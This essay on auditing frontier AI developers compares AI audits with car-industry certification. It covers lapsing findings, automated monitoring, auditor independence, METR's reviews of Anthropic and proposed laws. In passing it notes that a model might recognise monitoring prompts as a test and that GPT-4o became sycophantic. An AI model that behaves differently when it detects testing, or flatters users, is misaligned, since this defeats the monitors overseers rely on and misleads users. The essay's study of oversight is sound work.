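*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings should lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. An auditor might report that a chatbot resists requests for help with cyberattacks, and make that finding conditional on the developer keeping the same weights and filter and not letting the chatbot run code. If the developer added a code tool on 3 June, the finding would lapse that day rather than at the next audit. An automotive certificate has no such conditions for particular parts.

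The paper would combine this with reviews at different intervals. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, closely but infrequently. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that can change from day to day, such as the settings around a model and how the model responds to outside software.

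Such monitoring could be fairly simple. Suppose a program sends a chatbot 500 dangerous requests every day, and the chatbot normally answers 1% of them, or about five. The auditor sets an alarm to go off if the chatbot answers 13 or more in a day. If nothing has changed, chance alone will set it off about once every year and a half. If someone loosens the filter so that 4% get through, the chatbot will answer about 20 a day, and the alarm will have a more than 95% chance of going off on the first day.

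Monitoring would have been a better defence than a yearly audit against the change to Grok's instructions. But it can detect only what its questions cover, so 500 questions about cyberattacks would not have revealed that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. A model might also recognise the daily questions as a test. Testing the public product also can't show how the company's own staff use an unreleased model, so monitoring internal use would require records from inside the company.

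Automatic expiry also depends on the auditor listing the right assumptions. If the auditor leaves out the system prompt, the developer can rewrite the prompt and the finding will still appear valid. A safer default would be for findings to apply only to the exact configuration the auditor examined, and for the developer to justify extending them to other configurations.

### What fresh approval would cost

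Developers can reasonably object that fresh approvals would slow them down. If each of OpenAI's nine releases in a year had waited two weeks, as a part does at Astemo Americas, the waits would have totaled 18 weeks. A thorough review of a frontier model could easily take longer than checking a car part, and few people are qualified to do it.

Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to make the model less flattering, a change that the table would send for review. If OpenAI had needed approval first, people would have kept using the flattering version while it waited. Slow approval might also encourage developers to save up changes and submit them together, which would make faults harder to trace. The GPT-4o update shows that changes that look fine separately can go wrong together.

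The car industry varies its approval requirements. Customers may waive a submission, accept a signed warrant for a low-risk part, or give interim approval when they need a part urgently. A scheme for AI could let a developer withdraw a model, return to an approved version or tighten a safeguard immediately, and report it afterwards. Routine changes to prompts and filters could follow a plan agreed in advance. Relatively few changes would then need full approval before use, such as a new pretraining run, training that might add dangerous skills, or the weakening of a safeguard against a severe risk.

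Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on whether the developer can undo the harm. OpenAI could correct a chatbot's bad manners in a day, so releasing such a change to a few users first and rolling it back quickly if needed may do more good than a long review. Ford does something similar when it has a supplier prove one production line before the others. But a developer can't take back published weights, or instructions for a weapon that its model has already given someone, so a two-week delay is worthwhile for a better chance of preventing either.

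A lighter procedure for minor changes would tempt developers to call more of their changes minor. The yearly audit could help, because an auditor can check afterwards how the company classified its changes. Suppose a developer classed 400 changes as minor in a year and was wrong about 20 of them. An auditor who picked 50 at random would have about a 94% chance of including at least one of the 20. The auditor, or an expert working with the auditor, would still have to recognise the misclassification, which might mean testing the model with and without the change.

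## Who audits, who pays and who can act on a failed audit

An auditor who finds that a developer has misclassified 20 of its changes has to report this, knowing that the developer may decide whether to hire the same auditor again. Auditors of brake hose plants are in the same position, because each plant chooses and pays its certification body. The argument from cars to AI depends on auditors reporting faults despite this. Its fifth premise also requires someone able and willing to penalise the company for those faults, even if its model is in high demand.

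### How the car industry watches its auditors

Suppliers pay the certification bodies that audit them, so a strict body risks losing plants to a more lenient competitor. The IATF keeps this arrangement but makes leniency risky, because a body that lost IATF recognition would lose all its automotive clients at once.

The size of the industry also helps. IAOB, the IATF's American oversight office, covers 22 of the 41 recognised bodies and about 31,000 certified sites, 29% of the world's total. That averages 1,400 sites per body. If one hose plant leaves because its audit was too tough, the average body loses less than a thousandth of its clients. An AI auditor might have four clients, so losing one would mean losing a quarter of its business.

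The overseers also need to see real audits. Under TÜV NORD's terms, a plant must let witness auditors and IATF observers attend its audits, and must let the certification body send its final reports to the IATF. A plant that breaks these terms can lose its certificate. An observer can see whether the auditor checks the crimping press in person or accepts the supervisor's word, although auditors are presumably more careful when someone is watching.

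Plants can't easily switch certification bodies to find a lenient auditor either. They may not switch while their certificate is suspended or they have open findings, and after switching they must normally go through two surveillance audits before they can switch again. The new audit team can't include anyone who has audited the plant before. Consultants may not take part in an audit, even indirectly, which would seem to rule out advising the quality manager by phone during it.

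The carmakers in the IATF have good reason to enforce these rules, because they pay for many of the recalls that result when auditors become too lenient.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who measured the factories' smoke and waste water and reported to the state's pollution regulator. As in the car industry, the factories chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

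Researchers picked about half of 473 factories at random, randomly assigned auditors to them and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of these factories. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The factories that weren't picked kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew they needed to show compliance.

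Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

The factories under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of being closed by the regulator. More honest audits probably reduced pollution only because the regulator could act on them. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

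The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve without the rechecks. It also concerned measurements that an engineer could repeat, but much of an IATF audit consists of judgements on which two competent auditors could disagree, such as whether a plant has found the root cause of a fault.

AI tests would in some ways be easier to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke, which changes from day to day. A developer can keep the model version that the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same prompts through it months later. The second team would need secure access to the model, and someone other than the developer would have to choose which tests to repeat.

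### What supply-chain auditors report

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories in 66 countries in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors checked the factories against the kind of conduct code that large buyers of clothes, toys and electronics set for their suppliers. These codes cover matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety.

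Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when a member of the audit team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, Short and Toffel's team could not send anyone to recheck the factories. They adjusted for many differences between factories, but some of those that paid for their own audits may still have been better run. That probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because having an all-male audit team does not make a factory safer. Who conducts an audit, as well as who pays for it, seems to affect what goes into the report.

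The finding about repeat visits makes it harder to choose evaluators for AI developers. An evaluator who has spent months inside a developer knows which logs to request and which staff will answer candidly, but may also have become too friendly with those staff to judge the developer impartially. An audit team could keep some experienced members and replace others each year, but this requires more qualified evaluators than a small field may have.

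### Why carmakers can penalise a supplier

A carmaker that refuses to buy from an uncertified brake hose plant can usually find another supplier, but the plant has few other carmakers to sell to and can't replace the lost orders by selling to the public.

Carmakers can also penalize a supplier without dropping it, for example by withholding new contracts while still buying the parts already in production. A supplier that depends on winning the contract for next year's model will take this penalty seriously, and the carmaker can keep its assembly line running.

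Carmakers have much less power when there are few suppliers. Takata's few large competitors could not quickly replace it. In June 2016, after years of deaths and recalls, the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff reported that four carmakers were still selling new vehicles with Takata inflators that they would later have to recall. Those carmakers kept buying the inflators even though they knew far more about the danger than they could have learned from a certificate.

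### Who has a comparable hold over an AI developer

Business customers are the closest match for carmakers. They can often switch suppliers more easily, because a software company can move to another developer's model in days, whereas a carmaker has to approve a new supplier's hose before using it. But only a few developers make the most capable models. If one of them fails an audit, a customer that leaves may fall behind competitors that stay. If all of them fail, no developer that has passed will have a comparable model to offer.

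AI developers' customers also have less reason than carmakers to insist on certification. A faulty hose costs the carmaker money, but a bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions loses nothing directly when a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. The bank would probably demand a certificate covering wrong answers and leaked account details, but might not pay extra for one covering biological weapons.

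Insurers lose money when their clients cause harm, and they already inspect factories and ships before covering them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and that they require developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. An insurer could then charge more, or refuse cover, after a failed audit. This would work best for moderately large accidents. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion, so it has little reason to pay for inspections aimed at preventing the larger one.

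Investors can react to a failed audit within minutes by selling their shares, at least in a listed company. Securities law also gives them a claim if the company has misled them. However, they profit when a popular model comes out early, so they may prefer an auditor who doesn't delay it.

That leaves governments, which can act for people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Governments are also large customers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that they include audits in their purchasing rules, with stricter ones for health and defence. They can also make audits compulsory by law; otherwise, a developer can decline them. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic did not submit its latest model that September to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

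A government may still hesitate to suspend a developer, for the same reason that carmakers kept buying from Takata. Its own agencies may depend on the developer's model, or it may fear falling behind another country. But unlike a customer, a government can impose the same requirement on every developer in its market, so none of them gains by refusing.

### Four levels of assurance

An automotive certificate is either valid or not, and does not show how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this for AI audits. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company.

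Levels 3 and 4 go further, but neither is feasible yet. At level 4, the auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers.

An IATF auditor cannot rule out deception, just as PIP's auditors could not. A developer at level 2 could still deceive its auditors, but readers would at least know from the published level that this was possible.

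The paper also proposes an organisation to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States set up the board after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper is less definite about payment, but it calls for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests having every developer pay into a fund and the oversight body assign and pay the auditors. With only a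 few qualified auditors, though, random assignment may send a biology specialist to examine computer security.

Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that might gain from its proposals, including the evaluator METR and the insurer AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason to be careful about its optimistic claims on how quickly auditing can grow, but it doesn't affect the distinction between the levels.

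### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit whose staff commented on Anthropic's revised safety policy, has carried out some of the most thorough outside reviews of a developer so far. One, published in May, covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI speeding up AI research (METR 2026). METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

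METR then got much deeper access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

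METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. If AI is doing much of the work of building new AI, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than a developer's safety staff expect.

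Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

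The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the true figure more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but plausibly above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

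The difference matters because Anthropic's policy had an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones. The timing doesn't prove that METR prompted this statement, but someone who had read only the August report would have had little warning of it.

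Testing Anthropic's models would not have shown that the company's private estimate was less reassuring than its public one.

Others found it harder to act on the findings. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supported a call for Congress to subpoena the company.

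A hose plant's audit report is confidential too, but the IATF can read it without the plant's consent. AI needs a similar reader between the auditor and the public, with the expertise to understand the full report and the power to act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests sending unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

METR is also unusual in being funded by donations. According to METR, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With that funding it can risk annoying a developer, but it still needs access, which the developer can refuse.

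An evaluator's independence may also become harder to maintain as it gets closer to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and use of its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. This addresses financial interests but not familiarity, which was associated with fewer recorded violations in Short and Toffel's study.

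Evaluators with this much access also become targets for thieves. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

### What governments are adding

The White House's accord with developers is the furthest along. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

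Oddly, the companies are due to hire auditors a month before the standards for their controls are ready. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the meeting, adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls should monitor. The auditors could spend their first weeks helping to decide what they will later audit, which would weaken their independence. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing the dates.

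Three serious bills before Congress would give the government power to act on a failed assessment. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ mostly in who does the testing and how much approval a developer needs. The table compares them with the existing arrangements and a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

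| Arrangement | Who checks | What can happen after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| IATF 16949 | A recognised certification body that the plant chooses and pays | The plant loses its certificate and then much of its business |
| METR's reviews | METR, unpaid, at the developer's invitation | METR publishes its criticism, subject to redactions |
| White House accord | An auditor that the developer hires | No penalty under the accord |
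| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer may not release the model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | The government must convince a court that catastrophe is imminent |

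The SAFE AI Act would do most to make auditors financially independent of developers, because the evaluators would work for the government. They would test models before internal use as well as before release. The government would need to recruit them from a small pool of experts whom developers can pay much more. Most of the bill's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

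The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. The original bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

Politico published Anthropic's draft in October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The dispute was partly about whether evaluators should need a licence.

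Licensing evaluators would let the government withdraw a licence, as the IATF can withdraw its recognition of certification bodies. Without licensing, developers would be free to hire the least demanding evaluator. But a slow or badly designed licence could keep out good evaluators when there are already too few. METR criticised Anthropic's reports without a licence, but it took no fee for its November assessment. The case for licensing is much stronger once evaluators depend on developers' fees, as certification bodies depend on suppliers' fees. A temporary licence for organisations with a record of good work would let the scheme start quickly.

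The draft's court requirement could matter more. Carmakers can stop buying a supplier's hoses because the supplier has failed to show that its process works, without having to prove that a crash is imminent. If a government has to prove imminent catastrophe before it can stop a model, an audit that finds missing tests or unreliable records may not be enough, since the missing tests are the ones that would have shown the danger. Courts can protect developers from arbitrary decisions in other ways, such as by hearing a quick appeal after the government acts.

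International agreements are weaker still. In November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A developer could therefore fail an outside test without breaking any limit in the agreement.

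### Misled buyers and protected incumbents

Certification could make things worse if buyers trust the certificate too much. A hospital choosing a model may skip its own tests because the developer has passed an outside safety audit, even though the auditor looked mainly at the developer's records. Those tests might have found a problem. This can happen even if the developer is honest, and the careful notices on ISO certificates may not prevent it because few buyers read them.

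Without certificates, buyers rely on what developers publish about themselves, and the two versions of Anthropic's August report show how much this can leave out. A certificate that states its scope, its level of assurance and the model versions the auditor tested would be harder to misread than a plain badge. Publishing the main faults would help more. For example, if a hospital learned that the auditor had found no tests of medical advice, it would know to run its own.

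Critics also worry that certification protects established companies. Large developers can afford compliance departments and can send staff to the committees that write the standards. METR's assessment took only about half a year of one person's time, but Anthropic also had to prepare the data, arrange interviews and check the findings for secrets. A company with 20 employees would find this much harder than one with thousands. If the rules required every auditor to have worked at a large developer, former staff of the large developers would judge those developers' competitors.

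The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The original FRONTIER Act varied its duties with the developer's size, and one of its sponsors said it focused on a handful of companies. An exemption would protect most new entrants, but a small company can also build a dangerous model, particularly if it starts from published weights. A scheme could require little paperwork from small developers but still require outside tests of any model with dangerous abilities. A shared fund could pay for those tests, with each developer contributing according to its revenue.

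The car industry certifies many small plants, so certification does not have to reduce an industry to a few companies. But the car industry started with thousands of suppliers, while frontier AI already has only a few developers. Losing one hose plant hardly affects the supply of hoses, but withdrawing a leading AI developer's certificate could disrupt businesses and public services that use its models. A government that expected this disruption would be tempted to overlook the failed audit.

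Smaller penalties would be easier to use. A government could bar the developer from new public contracts, delay its next release or restrict internal use of its most capable model until the auditors confirmed that the problem was fixed. Existing customers could keep using their current versions unless the failure raised doubts about those versions' safety.
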